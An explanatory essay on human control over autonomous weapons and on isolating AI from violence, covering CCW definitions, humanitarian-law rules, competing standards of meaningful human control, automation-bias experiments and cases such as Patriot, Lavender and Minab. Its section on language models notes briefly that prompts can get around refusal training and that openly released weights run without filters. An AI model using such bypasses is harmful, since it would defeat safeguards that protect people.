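# Human Authority over the Use of Force and Keeping Machines Away from Violence

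## The two proposals and the background they need

Two proposals aim to stop machines from killing on their own initiative. The first, human authority over the use of force, is the principle that a person, and never a machine, must make the decision to use force. The second would keep machines away from violence, either by withholding knowledge of violence from them (information isolation) or by barring them from tasks that contribute to violence, regardless of what they know (non-involvement).

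Human authority is the more established proposal, with a large literature and a diplomatic process under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and many states want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but a conference in Geneva in November 2026 produced only an agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Isolation has no founding text, so anyone who wants to judge it has to assemble it from research on removing knowledge from AI models, companies' limits on military customers, and complaints about related problems. For instance, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *Digital Dehumanisation*, objects to reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them.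 That objection could support withholding such data from machines, but the coalition itself asks for human control and new international law.

The proposals are worth considering together because each would prevent some killings that the other would allow. A landmine kills without any person choosing the victim, but it holds no information about violence or anything else, so information isolation would leave it just as dangerous. A chatbot that can explain the battle of Verdun in detail fails any test of information isolation, yet people still make every decision to use force as long as nobody connects it to a weapon. Human authority might permit software that draws up a list of targets for an officer to approve, since a person still decides, at least on paper, but non-involvement would forbid it because the software plainly contributes to violence.

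### One strike, step by step

An army that wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar mounted on a truck might send a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area and then dives onto a target.

The first step is detection, in which a sensor registers that something is there. The drone's receiver picks up radar pulses, or its camera picks up a warm shape against cold ground. Software does this well, and few people could watch a raw signal for hours.

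Identification means working out what the thing is. A person does this by looking at an image and drawing on what they know about vehicles, the enemy and the place, while software compares the sensor readings with a stored "target profile". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the law of war, gives examples of what a profile can contain: the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction.

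Selection is choosing which of the identified targets to hit. For example, three radar trucks may be in range, one next to a school and one that looks like a decoy. A person can choose by weighing the school and the possible decoy, or a program can choose by applying a rule, such as taking the nearest truck or the first that matches the profile closely enough.

Engagement is the application of force, in this case the dive and the explosion. It is the easiest step to automate because it needs only a signal to the controls. The next step, assessment, is checking whether the strike destroyed the truck, whether it hurt anyone else, and whether a second strike is necessary. Software can compare images from before and after, but another sensor has to take the later image because the explosion destroys the munition's camera.

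So software can replace a person at every step, but the results vary greatly by step and landscape. An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human intervening in those steps. This definition follows the *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which states negotiate language on these weapons. Under the draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator set the parameters of its targets beforehand.

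Diplomats disagreed over whether the definition should include the word "identify". At one stage the draft dropped the word and covered systems that "select and engage" a target, which is also how the ICRC defines the class. Some were concerned that including "identify" would narrow the definition, presumably because a manufacturer could say that a person does the identifying and so exclude a weapon that selects and strikes its own targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recounts that the chair put the word back and added the sentence about parameters to meet this concern.

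According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair put two further understandings on record in September 2026. The first is that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The second distinguishes a particular formation that the attackers have picked out themselves from a category of targets within which the system finds its own. An officer who marks one column of four tanks has chosen the targets, but a weapon sent after any tank in the valley selects its own and remains inside the definition.

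The definition is wider than the phrase "killer robot" suggests, because it does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC includes mines, some loitering munitions, automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, and systems that protect armoured vehicles from projectiles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already chosen. It also excludes "decision support systems", computer tools that help people decide. That exclusion will matter a good deal for isolation.

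### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's place in this sequence in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person's approval before engaging. With a human on the loop, the weapon goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

The three arrangements differ in what happens if the operator faints. A weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop does. If the human is out of the loop, the operator's condition makes no difference.

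A weapon that truly waits for a person to approve each target is not an autonomous weapon under the definition, at least while it works in that mode. The other two arrangements do fall under it. The ICRC reports that almost all existing autonomous weapons have a human on the loop, who supervises the weapon and can intervene in real time. Many are fixed in place, and militaries mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships, in areas without civilians. A buried mine is a familiar example of a weapon with nobody in or on the loop. These limits on use are loosening, though. The ICRC points to a broader range of targets and to offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though ABC News adds that they have not been widely deployed.

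The labels describe where a person sits but not what that person understands. They also obscure a question that divides supporters of human authority, which is whether a person must decide on each target or only launch the weapon. Someone always launches it, and the ICRC insists that this makes the decision to attack a human one in every case. But that person usually does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. Requiring only a human launch would allow almost every autonomous weapon now in service, while requiring a human decision on each target would rule most of them out.

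### Three rules from the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its rules on attacks recur in the arguments over human authority. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out these rules with their treaty sources.

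Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times. They may attack only combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus can be a lawful target while it serves the army, but it is protected again afterwards, even though its shape, heat and speed may be unchanged.

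Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target if the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An ammunition truck is a military objective whether it is on an empty road or beside a crowded market, but attacking it beside the market may be unlawful. Boulanin and colleagues stress that both the harm and the advantage are hard to quantify, and that no formula sets how many civilian injuries a given advantage can justify. Statistical tools can estimate the harm, but according to Boulanin and colleagues, many experts hold that such an estimate cannot replace the judgement the law requires of a person.

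Precautions in attack are duties of care before and during the operation. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For example, if troops using a house as a post move out overnight, an attacker who learns of this in the morning must call off the strike.

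All of these duties fall on people, but an autonomous weapon changes when people have to carry them out. On one interpretation, an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues place the start at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger. The ICRC agrees, and concludes that before switching the weapon on, a commander has to assess every strike it might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. That is manageable for a ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea for ten minutes, but much harder to imagine for a drone that spends a day searching a town for vehicles to attack.

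### How a language model acquires knowledge

Isolation raises different technical questions, mostly about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Here, saying that a model "knows" something means only that it can produce correct statements about it or use it.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it on text from web pages, books and computer code, a stage called pretraining. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave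 to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6, and 0.9 gives about 0.1.

A model picks up facts by learning to predict text, not by having people enter them one at a time. Its weights come to encode a fact about artillery because the fact helps to predict sentences about artillery, which appear in many kinds of writing, including histories, news reports, novels, engineering manuals and court records. A finished model therefore has no separate part containing its knowledge of violence that someone could remove.

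The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or have people or other models score its answers and then adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This turns a system that continues text into one that follows instructions. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help in making a bomb, by rewarding it for declining until it does so habitually. This training changes what the model does with its knowledge but generally doesn't remove that knowledge, so a prompt that gets around the habit may still bring the information out.

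Filters work outside the model. One program, often a smaller AI model, screens a user's request before the main model receives it, and another screens the answer before the user sees it. A company can therefore replace a filter overnight without changing the model's weights, but anyone who downloads the weights of an openly released model can run it without a filter.

A model can also use information it did not learn in training. If a user pastes in a weapons manual, or the model retrieves one through a web search, the model can use the text during that conversation. Withholding material from pretraining does not by itself prevent this.

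### How target-recognition software differs

The software that recognises targets in a weapon is usually far narrower. Some of it follows fixed rules, such as firing at any object that approaches the ship above a certain speed and on a certain course. Some of it uses machine learning, typically a network trained on labelled images or radar returns that outputs a score for each category, such as 0.93 for "tank". Such a network has not been trained on history and cannot explain what a tank is for. The ICRC gives an example of what such software can miss. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce sensor readings similar to those of a soldier who is about to shoulder a rifle and shoot, but the law protects only the soldier who is surrendering.

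Information isolation barely applies to software of this kind. The software has no general knowledge of violence to withhold, and the weapon cannot work without data about targets, so withholding that data would amount to banning the weapon. The idea is at least coherent for a language model, which could still translate contracts or write code without detailed knowledge of weapons.

A language model could contribute to a lethal strike that involves no autonomous weapon. It might summarise intelligence reports, or rank possible targets before an officer approves one. Non-involvement would cover these decision-support tasks, which fall outside rules on autonomous weapons.

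## What counts as human control over lethal force

Judging whether humans have authority over a use of force requires a test that separates real human decisions from nominal ones. Since 2013 that test has usually been called "meaningful human control". It requires that people shape the use of force, are able to stop it, and understand it well enough to be held responsible for it. Campaigners, defence analysts and philosophers disagree about what this takes in practice, even for weapons that navies have operated for decades.

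Some of the conflict arises because people in this debate often use four words interchangeably. Authority is the right and duty to decide on the use of force. Control is the practical ability to make a weapon carry out that decision, and to stop the weapon. Judgement, which ought to come first, is weighing whether the target is lawful and whether the harm is justified. Oversight is watching the weapon work and stepping in if it goes wrong.

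A person can have some of authority, judgement, control and oversight without having the rest. An artillery commander has authority over a shell and has used judgement in firing it, but loses control of it when it leaves the barrel. A sailor at the off switch of an automatic gun has oversight, but may never have judged any of the objects it shoots at. An officer who approves targets without looking at them has authority, but very little judgement, control or oversight.

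### Article 36 and the individual attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British NGO named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. According to the note, this would be legal if the software could properly assess the legal principles.

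If both statements were British policy, "human control" could cover an aircraft that killed without anyone's approval. Article 36 therefore called for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, and set three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects, and must know why any specific object has been identified as a target. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

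Article 36 added that setting a weapon's parameters is clearly not enough to count as human control, since somebody always does that. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records that two months later a minister in the House of Commons defended the automatic modes of some defensive systems by saying that a person always sets the parameters.

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". One attack may include several objects, but in Article 36's view, human control ends once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a new assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects.

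### A standard that existing weapons can meet

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, begin with how soldiers, pilots and sailors already use weapons. They borrow a thought experiment in which a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. This is hardly human control, because the person knows nothing about what the shots hit. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. The difference, for Horowitz and Scharre, is that the pilot makes a judgement by combining the sensor readings with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the general situation.

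In "Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer" (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose three components of meaningful human control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. The weapon is designed and tested, and its operators are trained, well enough to give them effective control. These components don't require a person to pick each target or to be able to call the weapon back. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that fire automatically under human supervision, and they wanted a definition that those systems would meet.

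Horowitz and Scharre were arguing against a much stricter list of requirements from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. In 2014 ICRAC had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate on the target, and a means of quickly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre answer that commanders have lacked perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody could call back a stone from a sling. They argue that nearly all of military history would fail ICRAC's standard, so it does little to identify what is new in autonomy.

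That is a fair objection to the word "full", but a weaker defence of current practice. Armies relied on anti-personnel mines for generations, and Boulanin and colleagues recall that fences and warning signs failed to protect civilians from them before the 1997 treaty banned them. The sling is also a poor comparison in one respect, because the slinger cannot recall the stone but has already chosen whom to throw it at, while a weapon that searches for its own target leaves that choice open after launch.

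### Roff and Moyes on moving from one attack to the next

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for delegates in Geneva, starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly reject a machine applying force without any human control. The second is that pressing "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not count as human control.

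Roff and Moyes list several requirements for human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person must act while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention must remain possible afterwards. People must also be accountable to a certain standard. They spread these requirements over three stages: the design of the weapon and the training of its users, the attack itself, and the inquiry that follows if something goes wrong.

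Human control is mostly a matter of degree, and Roff and Moyes accept that deciding how much is sufficient will be a political choice. But they set a clearer rule that a weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to, and that each attack needs its own human legal judgement. They base this on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If a commander could treat a week of fighting across a province as one attack, a single legal judgement would cover every strike that week. A general's order to take the province therefore does not count as control, which has to be exercised at the tactical level, close to the events.

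Roff and Moyes's firmest rule depends on what counts as an attack, but nobody has settled how large an attack can be. They concede that the law does not specify how close together the targets must be or how long an attack may last.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, thought that policymakers had adopted the principle without a theory of it. They built one from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from their own decision-making mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. A person with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help someone lying in the street, and still be unable to leave the house. That behaviour comes from the person's own mind, but reasons do not govern it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven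 apply the same two tests to a weapon and its users, treated as one system.

Their tracking condition is that the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many devices stand between a person and the final effects. They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Let P be the proposition that children are present at the target. A system tracks P when two conditionals hold:

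- If P were true, the system would register that children are present.
- If P were false, the system would not register that children are present.

Both are claims about what *would* happen, so a run of correct answers does not establish them. One image classifier correctly distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by checking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The condition also requires a weapon to act on the facts it registers. If the presence of children gives the commander a reason to hold fire, the weapon must hold fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for probabilistic systems, provided that someone sets a reasonable reliability threshold for the purpose.

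The tracing condition requires that the system's conduct be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects. That person need not be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because they decided to drink before driving. Responsibility can also pass to someone else. An airline pilot should check that a collision-avoidance system will let them do their duty, but has to rely on engineers and inspectors, who may be responsible if they failed to do their part.

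Neither condition requires anyone to approve a target. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even where it does not always follow the operator's. So a weapon without a supervisor could in principle be under meaningful human control, and one that needs an officer's approval for every shot could fail to be. Boulanin and colleagues disagree as far as the law of war goes, arguing that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use because the law requires judgements about a specific attack.

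In practice the gap is probably narrower. To satisfy the tracking condition in a town, a weapon would have to react to changes, such as a soldier's surrender, that its sensors may barely register. The theory's more lasting weakness is that it does not settle whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a given weapon meets it, and that a system can be under full human control and serve a wicked purpose.

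### "Meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgment

The United States' formula is slightly older than Article 36's. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from November 2012 and requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 reissue, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), kept that standard. It also kept the duty of commanders and operators to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

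Unlike control, which has to last, judgement can end before the weapon starts searching. A commander who thinks carefully at dawn and then releases a weapon for the day has exercised judgement over the use of force, whatever the weapon encounters that afternoon. The word "appropriate" also lets the amount of judgement vary, so it might mean a decision about each target in a city but a single decision to switch the weapon on at sea. Horowitz and Scharre list some of the policy's requirements, including realistic testing against adaptive opponents, time limits on operation, protection against tampering, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the policy's wording on judgement sets no minimum, so an official could decide that very little was appropriate without contradicting it.

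The directive is also under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision curtailed human judgement over the use of force. This section discusses the formula in the 2012 and 2023 versions.

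Governments have argued over the word "meaningful" since their first round of talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks at that meeting, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. The usual objection is that the word is vague, to which Article 36 (2016) replies that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as vague until someone defines the control they describe. It prefers "meaningful" because the word is general and suggests human meaning, while the alternatives sound administrative or depend on context. It also suspects that some diplomats dislike the term because it did not come from a state.

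Vagueness is probably the lesser part of the dispute. Horowitz and Scharre observe that many supporters of meaningful human control also want a ban on autonomous weapons, and believe that such weapons are unlikely to meet the standard. A government that accepts the phrase may therefore be accepting most of a ban. There is also a legal question of whether the phrase only describes how to make sure that people obey the existing law of war, or adds a new rule that a weapon could break even if all its strikes were lawful. Horowitz and Scharre do not choose between these views, and their think tank, CNAS (2015), told delegates in Geneva that it was not taking a position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

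Other wordings are looser. Britain has settled on "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, and GGE reports have also used "sufficient" and "adequate". Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, acknowledges that the idea of meaningful human control caught on immediately but complains that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

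### Control by setting limits

Boulanin and colleagues give a more useful account of human control, based on what a weapon's user must be able to do. They say the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in a specific place, and must exercise judgement and intent in a specific attack. People can make both easier by limiting the weapon before they switch it on.

One form of control is to limit the type of target. A warship or an incoming missile is military by nature, and the user can assume that it will remain so while the weapon is active. That assumption is unsafe for a bridge and even less safe for people. Boulanin and colleagues think that weapons aimed at people would probably need a human to supervise them or make the decisions in all circumstances.

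Limits on area and duration keep the user's understanding of the place accurate. Multiplying area by duration gives a crude measure of their effect. A ship's gun that covers a radius of two kilometres, or about 12.6 square kilometres, for ten minutes comes to 2.1 square-kilometre-hours. A munition that searches a ten-kilometre square for six hours comes to 600, nearly 300 times as much. This is not a legal measure, and a stretch of open sea is easier to understand than the same area of farmland. But Article 36 argues that in equally complex surroundings a larger area and a longer time always mean less control. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* recommends a comparable test based on time, geography and the weapon's powers of discernment.

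The user should also know the type and number of munitions the weapon can deliver. That number limits how many engagements can follow from one human decision.

Users can also control the weapon's surroundings, for instance by declaring a zone closed to civilian ships, and they can supervise the weapon while it operates. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed, which is one per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. If a warhead counts as a payload, one armed drone needs three people and a group of twenty needs forty-one, which removes much of the advantage of using a large group.

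These measures can partly substitute for one another. If an enemy is likely to jam the radio link, supervision may fail, so the limits on targets have to be tighter from the start. Boulanin and colleagues tested different combinations on fictional attacks at a 2019 workshop in Stockholm and concluded that no single combination would suit every situation.

### Four cases

In the first case, a ship's crew switches a gun to automatic as missiles approach, while a supervisor stands ready to switch it off. In the second, an officer sends a munition with one warhead to search a ten-kilometre square for six hours and hit the first radar truck it finds. The officer has no further contact with it. In the third, an officer sees a truck on video and approves a strike. Jamming then cuts the link to the drone, which flies on for four minutes before it hits. In the fourth, an officer approves a list of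 forty targets that software has compiled. Most of the verdicts below are inferences, since none of these authors ruled on all four cases.

| Standard | Ship's gun | Six-hour search | Lost link | Approved list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Passes if the crew limit time and place | Fails | Passes | Fails unless the officer knows why each target is there |
| ICRAC statement (2014) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails without time to deliberate |
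| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Passes only where the officer can judge lawfulness in advance | Passes | Passes if the decisions are informed |
| Roff and Moyes | Passes if one salvo is one attack | Doubtful | Passes with a fail-safe | Fails without understanding |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Depends on tests of the gun | Fails if the munition ignores civilians nearby | Fails if the drone cannot respond to a change | Could pass even if the officer understands little |
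| US formula | Passes | Depends on what is "appropriate" | Passes | Depends on what is "appropriate" |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Passes | Fails in most inhabited places | Passes if planners allowed for jamming | Fails if approval is a formality |

The ship's gun fails only the ICRAC standards, because nobody can deliberate about an object that arrives within seconds. Some sympathisers find that too strict. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on ICRAC's website, concludes that any credible treaty will need an exception for such guns when they protect people from immediate attack, as long as crews keep them switched off until a warning comes and supervise them continuously. The gun meets the other standards for different reasons. Horowitz and Scharre require only that the crew understand what they have switched on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would want proof that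 the gun would spare a friendly helicopter.

The definitions disagree most about the six-hour search. Article 36 wants the operator to know why a specific object has been identified as a target, but at launch none has been. Roff and Moyes forbid a weapon to go from one attack to the next, a rule that doesn't apply to a munition with only one warhead. They would instead question the officer's information, which grows older for six hours while nobody can intervene. Horowitz and Scharre could accept the launch in an empty desert where every radar truck belongs to the enemy, but not in a farming district. The tracking condition shifts attention from the officer to the munition and depends on whether it would hold off if the truck were parked beside a school, which a munition that only matches radar signals would not do. Boulanin and colleagues would have the officer search a smaller area for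 less time, or keep someone watching who can abort the strike.

Whether the drone is still under human control after it loses its link depends on whether control has to last until impact. The officer chose that truck, with current information, and can answer for the choice, which is all that Article 36 asked for in 2013. Horowitz and Scharre would treat the drone like any missile that nobody can recall. But if a school bus pulls up in the third minute, the officer has an overwhelming reason to stop the strike and the drone cannot respond to it, so the tracking condition fails.

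Software that recognised the bus and aborted the strike would fix this, so more autonomy in the machine would give people more control here. The essay on ICRAC's website says of a missile of this kind that "the machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill". A supporter of human authority can probably accept that, because the software could only cancel a killing that a person had ordered.

When a person approves a target list produced by software, there is a human in the right place, but that human may contribute nothing to the decision. This arrangement involves no autonomous weapon under the GGE's draft definition, but Boulanin and colleagues warn that if approval only rubber-stamps a machine's calculation, the result could be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. The American formula is hard to apply here because its directive governs weapon systems, and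 the list comes from software used earlier in the process. CSIS argues that treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system would require a new definition.

Horowitz and Scharre let operators rely on other people's work. A pilot may trust the lawyers and planners who vetted a target because each is responsible for their own step. When a program does the vetting, nobody is responsible for that step unless a designer or commander takes it on. The tracing condition allows this, so an officer who understands little could still be part of a system under meaningful human control, provided that the list responds to the right reasons and someone earlier in the process understands how the software works. Article 36 requires the operator to know why each of the forty targets is on the list. It would reject this arrangement, because an officer in a hurry may not have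 time to find out.

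## When a person approves but does not control

An officer who approves forty targets from a list compiled by software has formally made forty decisions. How much control the officer has depends on how often he or she would have refused if the software had been wrong. An officer who would almost never have refused has no control over the targets, but may still be blamed for signing.

The usual explanation for empty approvals is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The effect is real, but it was fairly small in the one experiment on future officers, and it seems to be only part of the problem in recent wars. Reviewers also fail because they have too little time, or because the only evidence they can check is the same evidence that led to the software's error.

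### Experiments on trusting the machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, a thousand each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

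Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with experience. People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving its advice. The rate peaked at 25% among those who knew a little more and dropped to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know.

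These percentages measure how often people switched, whether or not switching was a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone that unsure has good reason to take advice. Background in AI seems to improve people's judgment of when to take it. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches were correct for those with the least background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

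*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. In the easier rounds, which a careful look could settle, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For trials where the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

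Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of the machine a much bigger problem than trust. I would discount that figure because it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The number of trials used to calculate it roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

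An error rate of 8% is encouraging, but the cadets had an important advantage because their AI was right only about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate. An officer whose software has been right two hundred times in a row is therefore at greater risk of such an error than a cadet who has just watched it fail.

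### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is the classic wartime example. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. According to SpaceNews, a battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot engagements were shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted eight Iraqi missiles destroyed and possibly a ninth. Nine missiles and two friendly aircraft make eleven engagements, which fits the 18% figure. The Board judged the system a "substantial success", but MIT Technology Review reports that the Board also found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators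 to trust the software.

That approach suited the heavy missile attacks that planners expected. The actual attacks were much lighter, so the crews' settings and habits were poorly suited to them. CNAS (2017) attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures, which seems right. The crews were there to prevent this kind of mistake, but the army had taught them that the software was usually more reliable than their own judgment.

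People can also go wrong by overruling a machine. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Lavender

The best-known allegation of empty approval concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972, that the army had marked tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination. According to the passage reprinted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the program's lists without having to examine the underlying intelligence. One source described human staff as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20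 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

Such a check catches only one type of mistake. If the program flags a militant's male cousin instead of the militant, the cousin still passes the check. +972 put Lavender's error rate at 10%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

The army confirms that its intelligence officers use AI but says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues say that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

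The use of AI is established, while the review times and the error rate rest on +972's sources. The footnote may be right about the seconds, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because commanders who decide that a certain level of machine confidence is good enough have made a human decision only about a threshold. Someone still has to decide about the particular man on the list, and an officer under orders to accept that threshold has little left to decide. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue, in general terms, that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, and the individual operator may not be biased.

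### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. An Associated Press investigation (2026) found that at least one was American. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second strike, in the city of Lamerd. US Central Command denies responsibility for Lamerd. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry into Minab by 23 October.

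American forces used AI heavily in the campaign. Officials told reporters that the forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources, proposes targets and suggests weapons. According to the White House, the military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) presents this figure alongside critics' fears of inadequate review.

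Officials also agree fairly widely that outdated intelligence led to the strike, though all of them are unnamed. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years earlier. Some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) takes this account from a Bloomberg investigation.

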